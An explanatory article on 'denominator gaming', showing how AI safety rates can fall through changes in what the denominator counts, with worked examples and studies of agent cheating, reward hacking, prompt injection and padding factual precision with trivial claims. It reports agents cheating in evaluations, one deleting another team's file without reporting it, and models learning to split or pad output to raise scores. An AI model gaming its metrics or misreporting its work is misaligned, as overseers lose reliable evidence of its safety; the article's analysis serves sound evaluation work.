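# Denominator gaming in safety rates for AI models and agents

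## What a safety rate counts and where such rates are used

A safety rate is a safety score expressed as a fraction. The numerator counts bad events, such as harmful actions, or sometimes good ones, such as true claims. The denominator counts the units the evaluator divides by, such as actions, claims, conversations or miles. Many published results on the safety of AI models take this form, so a result can improve because either the numerator or the denominator changes.

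Denominator gaming means improving a safety rate by changing what the denominator counts, or how large it is, without a matching fall in harm. A company can do this on purpose, and a model can learn to do it if training rewards a low rate. An evaluator can also produce a flattering rate unintentionally by picking the unit that is easiest to count. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but each takes different evidence to establish, and a flattering unit alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

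### One log, several rates

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to process its refund requests. The shop's one rule is that the agent must check the receipt before it pays. The log below covers five runs. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish, and here each task is one day's queue of requests. On the fifth day, the agent declined the task and did nothing.

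| Run | Actions | Refunds paid | Refunds paid without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 16 | 4 |

The agent broke the rule four times. From that one fact the shop can compute all of the following:

| Rate | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per action | 4 / 50 | 8% |
| Violations per refund paid | 4 / 16 | 25% |
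| Runs with a violation, per run | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Runs with a violation, per run in which the agent acted | 2 / 4 | 50% |

The shop could also calculate a fifth rate by working out violations per action for each of the four active runs (0%, 8.3%, 12% and 0%) and averaging the results. This gives 5.1%, because the short, clean runs count as much as the long, bad one.

The gap between 8% and 25% comes from the difference between a unit and an opportunity. A unit is whatever the denominator counts. An opportunity is a unit in which the harm could have occurred, such as paying a refund but not looking up an order. Of the 50 actions in the log, 34 could not have broken the rule, so the 8% depends heavily on how much other business the agent had that week. Fifty more lookups would halve the 8% and leave the 25% unchanged.

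All of these figures are correct. An owner needs the 25% to judge how far to trust a single payment and the 40% to judge how often a day goes wrong. The per-run figure doesn't reflect how many unchecked refunds a run contains, so run 3, with three, counts the same as run 2, with one. A percentage misleads when someone reports it without its unit or compares it with another shop's percentage that uses a different unit.

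### Why evaluators divide at all

The number of violations depends on how much work the agent did. Four violations in five runs is a much higher rate than four in a year of daily runs, and comparing totals is not very informative when one model took 100 tests and another took 1,000. Dividing violations by runs or tests corrects for this difference, provided that the denominator is a sensible measure of use.

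The same problem affects public records of harm, on a larger scale. In April, Santoro (2026) applied the argument in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* to the databases where researchers and international bodies collect AI incidents. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at detecting or reporting failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. A regulator should respond differently in each case, but cannot tell from the count alone which one it is.

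Santoro treats self-driving cars as an exception because they have usable denominators. The numerator is crashes and injuries, and US reporting rules, vehicle registers and on-board data make it possible to divide by miles, vehicles or hours of autonomous driving. Miles are not equally dangerous, though, since a mile of empty motorway offers fewer chances to hit somebody than a mile of city centre. For deepfakes, one could divide by the number of synthetic files, the number of people who saw them or the number of settings in which they could do damage, but nobody keeps a register of any of these. For hiring, Santoro cites a Harvard Business School estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. That estimate counts companies, but the harm happens in individual hiring decisions, and no one knows how many of those AI has shaped.

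Medicine gets the longest treatment, because hospitals already record adverse events and still have no agreed way of turning them into rates. Santoro weighs three possible denominators:

- The model inference, that is, every output an AI system produces, whether or not a clinician ever sees it. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of these, mostly in the background.
- The AI-assisted clinical decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records do not flag such decisions today, though better logging could fix that.
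- The patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Hospitals could estimate this one most easily from the data they have, but it lumps a trivial use of AI together with one that drove the central judgment.

Suppose one patient is harmed during a stay that involves 300 model outputs and ten AI-assisted decisions. The harm rate is one in 300 per output, one in ten per decision, or one in one per stay. Santoro defines a denominator as the number of opportunities for harm. By that definition, the clinical decision is arguably the best of these units, because an output that nobody reads and nothing acts on can hardly injure anyone. Even with perfect logging, a rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision has two limits. It cannot show that the AI caused those outcomes, which would require a comparison with unassisted care. A single overall rate can also hide a much worse one for some group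 of patients, so Santoro wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway.

### Rates in current use

Evaluators who run their own tests can calculate a safety rate more easily than a regulator reading incident reports, because they can count what they ran. They still have to choose a unit to count, and different evaluators have chosen quite different units.

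Safety rates for agents are often calculated per run. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the share of runs in which a model attempted to cheat. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system within stated limits, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating. A second language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions. The share of runs with attempted cheating was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI could have used the same labels to calculate a share of actions, which would presumably be far smaller, because one forbidden step in a long run makes the whole run count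 as cheating. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cases.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, also counts runs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results launched at the start of December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring by a shortcut instead of doing the job. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's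 Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models is much less certain than the gap between them and the worst.

It is easy to get the unit wrong when repeating such figures. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario, so the rate must be a share of runs. The same article says that indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded against an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in "94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure most likely means the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.943, and p is about 17%. On those assumptions, 94% per series of 15 attempts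 and 17% per attempt describe the same weakness.

The usual measure for attacks by people is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that the judges rate as successful. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants try to break models' safeguards for prize money, and it counts every message from a participant as an attempt. By that count, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. Gray Swan also reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke at least one model. Both rates are valid, but the average participant sent well over a thousand messages, and each failed message from a persistent attacker lowers the first rate and does not change the second.

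The name of a rate can suggest the wrong unit. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work alongside people on 397 tasks, and one of its measures is the Action Safety Rate. A judge checks every action, but a task counts as safe only if all its actions were safe, so the denominator is the number of tasks. In the shop's log, 46 of 50 actions were safe, or 92%. Under the *HAS-BENCH* rule, the rate would be three runs in five, or 60%, if the run without any actions counts as safe. The paper also reports the share of tasks that end without a breach of safety rules, calculated only on the 35 tasks in which the agent needed a person's authorisation for a protected step, which comes close to dividing by opportunities.

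How an evaluator counts refusals matters as much as the unit. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which government institutes and offices from several countries and the European Commission ran together. The pass rate is the share of all tasks that human annotators marked as a pass. Refusing a malicious request counts as a pass and refusing a harmless one counts as a fail, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. Under the published formula, cases that were impossible to assess, for example after a technical failure, stay in the pass rate's denominator. The testers dropped these cases from the denominator of another rate, the share of tasks on which the AI judge and the human annotator disagreed, because the AI judges did not have the option of answering "not applicable".

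*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) handles inaction differently. Its benchmark puts agents in charge of trades, wages, prices and credit advice in 828 simulated cases, and each decision ends as a compliant action, a violation or no action. The violation rate is the share of executed actions that break the rule under test, so its denominator excludes cases without an action. The paper reports the share of these cases separately and warns that a higher share means more abstention, not more safety. Excluding these cases avoids crediting an agent for doing nothing, but it also means that the agent's behaviour determines how many of the 828 cases the rate describes.

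Counting only successful runs can change a rate even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found that, without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of all passes involved it. Kouremetis compares this with two earlier results. The US standards institute NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the benchmark Cybench, and the Meerkat study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Meerkat's figure is also a share of successes, so it can be compared directly with the 37.1%, which is eleven times as high. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, so the matching figure is the share of all runs that ended in a cheated pass. On average, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the challenges and solved 26.1% without cheating, which makes that share 15.4%, about fifty times NIST's 0.3%, assuming that NIST's logs included failed runs. Both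 comparisons support Kouremetis's conclusion that earlier audits understated the problem by an order of magnitude. Dividing 37.1 by 0.3, however, would give a factor of 124, more than double the like-for-like figure, only because the two percentages have different denominators.

The table sorts these rates by who controls the denominator.

| Rate | Evaluation | What the denominator counts | Who controls it |
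|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs per run | AISI | Runs of cybersecurity tasks | Evaluator |
| Cheating runs per run, averaged over scenarios | Gray Swan, reward hacking | Runs in 25 scenarios | Evaluator |
| Fully safe tasks per task | Wu and colleagues | Tasks | Evaluator |
| Passes per task | Seah and colleagues | All tasks, including harmless ones | Evaluator |
| Violations per executed action | Ling and colleagues | Decisions in which the agent acted | Evaluator sets the cases, model decides whether to act |
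| Cheated passes per pass | Kouremetis | Runs that reached the answer | Evaluator sets the tasks, model's success decides the rest |
| Successful attacks per attempt | Gray Swan, public competitions | Messages from participants | Evaluator sets the rules, attackers decide how many to send |

Three further rates concern what a model writes more than what it does. An over-refusal rate is the share of the harmless requests in a test that a model refuses. The evaluator controls the denominator by writing the requests, and also decides what share of them sound dangerous. Factual precision is the share of a text's checkable claims that evidence supports. Here the model controls the denominator, because the number of claims and how obvious they are depend on what it writes. The model also controls the denominator of errors per token (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes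 as a unit), because a longer answer has more tokens whether or not it has more content.

Once a product is in public use, the rates that matter most are incidents per user or per message. The developer's logs contain the number of users and messages, and outsiders normally have to accept the developer's figures or do without them.

### Gaming, unknown denominators and denominator neglect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People under pressure to lower a safety rate can change its denominator as readily as they can reduce harm.

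Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such pressure has already distorted published safety scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their makers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. This concern applies to gaming through the numerator as well as the denominator. Cotra is pointing out that evidence is missing, which does not show that any particular score is inflated.

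An unknown denominator is a different problem from a gamed one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts and sorted by a language model. The site rates 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. This is a percentage of reports, so it describes how bad the reported incidents were, not how often agents misbehave. Estimating that frequency would require the number of times people used agents over the same period and some idea of how many users with a bad experience write about it. No one is gaming the rate of misbehaviour here, because none is given. The remedy is to obtain the missing count rather than to replace a poor one, as a gamed rate would require.

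Denominator neglect is a reader's habit of attending to the numerator and ignoring the denominator. In the textbook illustration, people can win a prize by drawing a red bean from either a small bowl with one red bean among ten or a large bowl with eight among a hundred. Many choose the large bowl, where the odds are worse, because it contains more red beans. Someone who hears of 157,308 successful attacks on AI models and never asks about the 5.7 million attempts makes the same mistake. Denominator neglect tends to make a system look more dangerous than it is, while denominator gaming makes it look safer. Asking "out of how many?" corrects only for neglect. To guard against gaming, the reader also has to ask what the units were, how many of them were opportunities for harm, and who decided how many there would be.

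## How a rate can fall while harm stays the same or grows

Suppose that by the end of a month the shop's refund agent has taken 200 actions, and 10 of them were refunds paid without a check, a violation rate of 5%. The next month it takes 300 more actions, 6 of which break the rule. The log now holds 16 violations in 500 actions, or 3.2%. The rate has fallen by more than a third, although the total number of violations has risen by 60%.

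The rate fell because the new actions broke the rule less often (2%) than the old ones (5%). To see that this always decides the matter, let a log contain H harms in N units, and add n units that contain h harms. The rate falls when

(H + h) / (N + n) < H / N.

Multiplying out gives NH + Nh < NH + Hn. The term NH cancels, which leaves Nh < Hn, or

h / n < H / N.

So additions lower a rate exactly when their own rate is below the existing one. They do not have to be harmless.

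If a log has H violations in N actions, lowering the rate to a target t by adding harmless actions takes n = H/t − N of them. The shop's log has 10 violations in 200 actions, so going from 5% to 2.5% takes 200 harmless actions, reaching 1% takes 800, and reaching 0.5% takes 1,800. Each halving of the rate requires doubling the length of the log. If the added actions have a violation rate q, the number needed is (H − tN) / (t − q). When q is 2%, the agent reaches 3% after 400 more actions and 8 more violations, but no number of such actions will bring the overall rate down to 2%.

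If a fraction r of the actions in a log are harmful, one more harmful action leaves the rate unchanged when the log grows by 1/r actions in total, including the harmful one. At a rate of 5%, the log must grow by 20 actions, so 10 harmful actions in 200 become 11 in 220, which is still 5%. Any further harmless action lowers the rate. At 0.1%, the log must grow by 1,000 actions, so the lower the rate already is, the more harmless actions it takes to hide one more harmful one.

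### Padding, splitting, exclusion and dilution

There are four ways to change the denominator. For the last row of the table, assume that 100 of the 200 actions dealt with disputed orders and included 9 of the violations, while the other 100 dealt with routine orders and included 1.

| Route | Definition | Change to the 10-in-200 log | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adding harmless units that serve no purpose except to enlarge the denominator | The agent looks up old orders 200 more times | 10 / 400 = 2.5% |
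| Splitting | Dividing the same work into more units | The log records each action as two | 10 / 400 = 2.5% |
| Exclusion | Leaving some outcomes out of the count | The shop drops 20 actions with incomplete records, 4 of them violations | 6 / 180 = 3.3% |
| Dilution | Raising the share of easy or low-risk cases | The agent handles 300 more routine actions, with 3 violations | 13 / 500 = 2.6% |

Splitting work into more log entries lowers the rate only if the violations are not split in the same proportion. If every entry, including each violation, became two, 10 violations in 200 entries would become 20 in 400, and the rate would still be 5%.

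The central rule reverses for exclusion. Dropping m units that contain k harms lowers the rate exactly when k/m is above the overall rate, H/N. The 20 dropped actions had a violation rate of 20%, so the overall rate fell. If all 20 had been clean, the overall rate would have risen to 10 in 180, or 5.6%.

Dilution doesn't change the agent's violation rate on either kind of order, which stays at 9% for disputed orders and 1% for routine ones. In a test of fixed size, it can also reduce the number of violations. A test with 40 disputed and 160 routine actions would produce about 5 violations in 200, again 2.6%, and an owner whose customers mostly bring disputes would learn little from it. Padding follows the same arithmetic, but the routine orders in a diluted log, unlike padding, are work that somebody wanted done.

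### Pooled and averaged rates

Averaging the rates of single runs, as in the shop's first log, can give a very different result from pooling all the units. If one run has 1 violation in 2 actions and another has 0 in 98, pooling gives 1 in 100, or 1%, while averaging 50% and 0% gives 25%. The pooled rate is the chance that an action picked at random from all 100 breaks the rule, and the average is the chance if a run is picked at random first and then an action within it.

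The pooled rate and the average of the per-run rates can also move in opposite directions. If the next two runs have 1 violation in 10 actions and 3 in 90, the pooled rate rises from 1% to 4%, while the average falls from 25% to 6.7%. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019), which is about website experiments, notes that the search company Yandex had found such disagreements in practice. In those experiments, users correspond to runs and visits to actions.

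*AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses both kinds of figure, averaging policy violations over runs but dividing total human interventions by total steps. For web experiments, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, prefer the average of per-user rates because it gives each user equal weight, heavy users distort it less, and the experimenters control the number of users. That last advantage applies only partly to agents, because the evaluator sets the number of runs but the agent still determines how long each one is. In the example, padding the clean run doesn't change the average, but padding the bad run from 2 actions to 100 cuts it from 25% to 0.5%. The average is also undefined if a run has no units, as *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) points out, so someone has to decide how to treat a day on which the agent did nothing.

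Neither figure shows whether violations cluster. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes an agent that stayed within its violation budget on average but not in each episode (one run in a simulated world). In another test world, an agent trained to meet the budget on average committed more than one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for an agent trained to meet it in each episode.

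### Intent, training pressure and accident

**Intent** requires that a person knew a change in the denominator would make the score look better and made it for that reason. Showing this requires evidence from messages or timing, or the lack of any other explanation. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a model to show how a strategic platform could game the exposure metrics regulators use under British and European online-safety law. They don't claim that any platform has done so.

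**Training pressure** requires no such knowledge from anyone. The evidence for it is behaviour that grows during training and changes when the reward changes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward that gave 40% weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps and the reward rose together as the model learned splitting from this formula. One problem that took 19 steps early in training later took 39, with simple additions spread over several steps. If three steps were wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps would have risen from 84% to 92% without any improvement in the mathematics. On test problems, this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four formulas compared.

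The opposite happened when Rahman and colleagues divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model packed entire solutions into a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports one-step answers, under a baseline that penalised answers with more steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques instead padded its output by repeating identical ones, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgment declined.

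A common training method called GRPO samples several answers to a question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the resulting correction by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore receives a hundredth of its penalty on each token, and one of 1,000 tokens receives a thousandth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division, along with a second adjustment for how much rewards vary within a question, wrong answers became substantially shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) again found that wrong answers were longer than right ones under GRPO. None of these rewards was a safety rate, so the results show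 how a denominator can affect what a model learns, but not how often this affects safety scores.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over by mistake from the earlier stage of training, where it does no damage because every text has the same length. The models then adapted to the division during training.

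**Accident** covers changes in a denominator that nobody sought and no training rewarded. Dmitriev and colleagues collected several examples at Microsoft. When the company moved a module higher up the MSN home page, displays of the module rose by 200% and clicks on it by 74%, so the click rate fell by 40%. The team wanted more clicks, so the rate made a success look like a failure. If each click had been an injury, the injury rate would have fallen by 40% while injuries rose by 74%. In another experiment, links opened in a new tab, so users no longer pressed the back button to return to the home page. Those returns had been quick reloads, and without them in the log the average loading time rose by 8.32%, even though the change had not slowed the page.

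Accidental exclusion can also make a system look worse. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless written instructions, called skills, make agents more likely to act on harmful requests. They dropped runs that their judges could not resolve, unless the judges had already identified a violation. Dropping only runs without a known violation pushes the violation rate up. On one benchmark of 65 harmful requests, the rate for one model, Nemotron-30B, was 65.5% without skills and 66.7% with them. Those percentages fit 36 of 55 runs and 34 of 51. If all the missing runs were safe, the rates would be 55% and 52%, and the small increase would become a decrease. The study's main finding does not depend on this comparison, since the rate rose for all five models on all three benchmarks, by 10.3 percentage points on average.

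### Hard cases

The definition of denominator gaming turns on whether a fall in harm matches the fall in the rate. One can check this by splitting the change in two:

new rate / old rate = (new harms / old harms) × (old units / new units).

Only the first factor on the right concerns harm.

Suppose an agent commits 10 violations in 200 actions over a month, a rate of 5%. If it double-checks receipts while doing the same work, it takes 100 extra actions and prevents 4 of the violations. The rate falls to 6 in 300, or 2%, so harm has fallen by 40% and the rate by 60%. The checks serve a purpose, so they are not padding, but the rate overstates what they achieved. Divided by the original 200 actions, the new rate would be 3%. If the checks had prevented nothing, the rate would still have fallen to 3.3% because of the larger denominator, however sensible the checks looked. A single log can't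 show whether the checks prevented any violations. Finding out requires comparing the same tasks with and without them.

The opening example is also ambiguous. If the 300 new actions were the same kind of work as before, done more carefully, then the agent has improved, and violations rose only because it did more work. If they were easier work, the lower rate is due to dilution. The central rule gives 3.2% in both cases, so the reader has to know what the new actions were.

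A rate can still mislead when its denominator counts only opportunities for harm. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control models on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks and divided violations by triggered events, which are moments when a safety rule starts to apply, such as when the robot grasps an object that it must then hold steady. Robots that failed at a task triggered more of these events because they dropped things and tried again. The extra events raised the overall rate, because failed attempts had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones. A robot that stalls early, however, triggers few events and can appear safe merely because it never got far enough to do damage.

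From the simplest tasks to the longest, the share of attempts with at least one violation rose from 12% to 60%, and violations per event roughly doubled, but the time spent in violation per event fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between this last figure and the per-attempt figure to the growing denominator, and report both.

Better care can raise a hospital's infection rate. Hospitals commonly measure urinary infections from catheters per day of catheter use. A good prevention programme avoids unnecessary catheters, and the patients spared them tend to be at low risk. The remaining catheter-days are riskier on average, so the infection rate per catheter-day may rise, as *Catheter associated urinary tract infections* warns. In the shop's log, dropping all routine orders would cut violations from 10 to 9 but raise the rate from 5% to 9%, so rewarding a lower rate would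 encourage the shop to keep those orders even if it didn't need them.

### Is a rate unsafe as a target when the judged party controls the denominator?

Put as an argument, the case against such targets has four premises:

1. The judged party gains from a lower rate.
2. It can change the number or the kind of units in the denominator.
3. It can add low-harm units, or remove high-harm ones, more cheaply than it can reduce harm.
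4. The judge looks at the rate and does not correct for the change.

If all four hold, the party can reach its target without reducing harm, so reaching it is no evidence that harm fell.

Premise 1 is true by construction when the rate is part of a training reward. For companies, it depends on the consequences of the score. Burnat and Davidson argue that a metric becomes a target once a regulator announces it as a compliance test, which is Goodhart's law applied to audits. A rate does not become a target in this way if a researcher calculates it afterwards from logs that nobody expected to be scored.

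Premise 2 fails when the evaluator fixes the units, as AISI does by counting runs. Statisticians who analyse web experiments call the equivalent condition the stable denominator assumption, which means that the change being tested does not affect the denominator. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gives the example of dividing a user's active days by the days since that user joined the experiment, which no redesign of the app can alter. Actions per run do not meet this condition, since almost any change to an agent affects how many it takes.

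The third premise is the most open to doubt. Extra actions take time and computing power, and the 1,800 lookups that would lower the shop's rate from 5% to 0.5% might take more resources than repairing the agent. Splitting existing actions into smaller steps takes far less, because it requires only a more detailed log. Training may penalize a model very little for either, unless the reward includes a penalty for length. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the number of steps doubled even though responses were capped at 2,048 tokens.

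Premise 4 is the easiest for a judge to make false. Dmitriev and colleagues advise experimenters always to report the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio. A regulator who saw violations rise from 10 to 16 would not mistake a fall in the rate to 3.2% for progress. Raw counts help less when cases are excluded, because those cases appear in neither number.

So control of the denominator makes a rate a bad target only if the party also has a motive, an easy way to use that control and a judge who does not check. A rate with a fixed denominator can still be gamed. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the platform cannot change the denominator, because the score is an average over everything it shows. But it can choose between versions of the same harmful post, and in their made-up catalogue a detector gives one version a score of only 0.10. A platform that showed only that version would pass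 a limit of 0.20 even though all its content was harmful.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in for the true goal hackable if pursuing it can lead to a worse result on the true goal. They prove that a stand-in can be unhackable only when it or the true goal ranks all behaviour equally, provided the system may behave in any way at all, including at random. Their proof covers rewards that add up over the steps a system takes. It does not directly cover a rate whose denominator the system can change, because such a rate does not add up in this way. It does cover a plain count of violations, so dropping the denominator would not remove the problem.

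## Padding factual precision with true but trivial claims

A model can raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, by adding obvious claims. In a biography, "she was a person" is certain to be true and counts as much as the subject's date of birth.

### How a text becomes a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a method that most later scores follow:

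1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three of them.
2. Check each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

A model's FActScore is the average of these percentages over all the requests it answers. Every fact has the same weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among the metric's basic assumptions.

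Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the facts in them. The share of facts judged supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Annotators could also label a fact irrelevant, in which case it stayed in the denominator but did not count as supported. The human procedure therefore penalised off-topic padding. The penalty was largest for PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results and would have scored about 85% if its irrelevant facts had been left out. In the automated version, a language model checks only whether the source supports each fact, so a true but off-topic fact counts as supported.

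Biographies consist almost entirely of facts, but most other texts also contain advice, opinions or examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces a metric that extracts only verifiable claims. It searches Google for each claim, retrieves up to ten results, and uses a language model to judge whether they support the claim. Song and colleagues showed annotators VeriScore's lists of claims next to those of SAFE, an earlier metric, and the annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. SAFE had split a single statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". From another text it had extracted "3.2 is a number". Extracting claims this way pads the denominator even if the writer did nothing unusual.

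VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. The denominator is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

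### Errors per claim, per sentence and per token

A hypothetical biography of 10 sentences and 200 tokens makes 20 claims, 5 of which are unsupported and count as errors. The table shows how three error rates change when the writer changes the text but leaves the errors in place.

| Version | Errors | Per claim | Per sentence | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 25% | 0.50 | 2.5% |
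| Same claims in 20 sentences and 400 tokens | 5 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| Same claims packed into 5 long sentences | 5 | 25% | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| Original plus 20 trivial true claims, in 20 sentences and 400 tokens | 5 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 1.25% |

Wordiness alone halves the errors per token, and it also halves the errors per sentence if it adds sentences. It doesn't change the errors per claim, which is a good reason to count claims. Only the trivial claims in the last row lower that rate.

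Errors per sentence also depend on the kind of text. Song and colleagues counted 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in stories written by GPT-4 and 2.31 in its continuations of non-fiction books. If one claim in ten were wrong in both, the continuations would have 77 times as many errors per sentence as the stories.

The choice of unit can change which model looks more accurate. Amatya and colleagues published counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and for a version of it after the first stage of training for factual accuracy. On 247 general questions, the trained version made fewer errors per answer than the original (8.4 against 9.4), and its error rate per claim was almost the same (32.9% against 32.2%). But its answers were much shorter and had more claims in each sentence, so it made about a third more errors per sentence (0.57 against 0.43).

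For a reader who needs a text with no errors, the useful denominator is the number of texts. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 90.5% on a score that combines the share of its claims that were on the list with the share of the list that it included, but only 27.9% of its texts contained every listed claim and no others. Small chances of error add up. If a text makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct, it has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

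A model that isn't padding its answers does not gain factual precision by writing more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that precision gradually falls as answers get longer, and Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were less reliable than early ones. A model under pressure to raise its precision therefore has two easy options besides learning more. It can write less, or it can add claims that are less likely to be false than its average claim, which satisfies the central rule for lowering a rate.

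### Models tuned to write filler

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first showed clearly, in *CORE*, how much such claims can raise the score. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles, one full of trivial statements and one that repeated easy facts in different words. Mistral 7B, a small open model, imitated these samples to write biographies of several hundred other people. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral on the results to write in one of the two styles when given an ordinary request for a biography. They did the same with GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. The second column of scores below comes from CORE, their filter for trivial and repeated claims.

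| Writer of the biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned to be trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, tuned to be trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, tuned to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher with trivial claims than Mistral did with ordinary answers. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model has to know something about a person before it has a safe fact to repeat. The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. Trivial claims raised Mistral's score on culture and entertainment from 81.5% to 88.7%. On medical questions, which Jiang and colleagues scored with SAFE, trivial claims barely changed the score (83.4% to 83.6%), while repetition raised it to 87.3%.

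These models replaced real content with filler. A second test was closer to strict padding because it left the errors in the text. Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the tuned models. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. If corruption cuts a score from 54% to 27%, adding about 93 claims for every 100 existing ones, with 83% of the added claims supported, restores it to 54%. With CORE, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals.

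The researchers produced the filler on purpose in both tests, so the results show that the score is easy to inflate, but not that models inflate it without being told to.

### How CORE chooses which claims count

CORE runs after the splitting step and before the checking step. It selects claims as follows:

1. The evaluator, or a language model, lists statements that are true of almost any subject in the field. For biographies these might be that the person exists, breathes or is famous.
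2. A second model estimates how probable each claim in the text is, given whichever listed statement makes it most likely. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 50% has a weight of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. Claims that follow from the list drop out.
3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitters sometimes invent claims.

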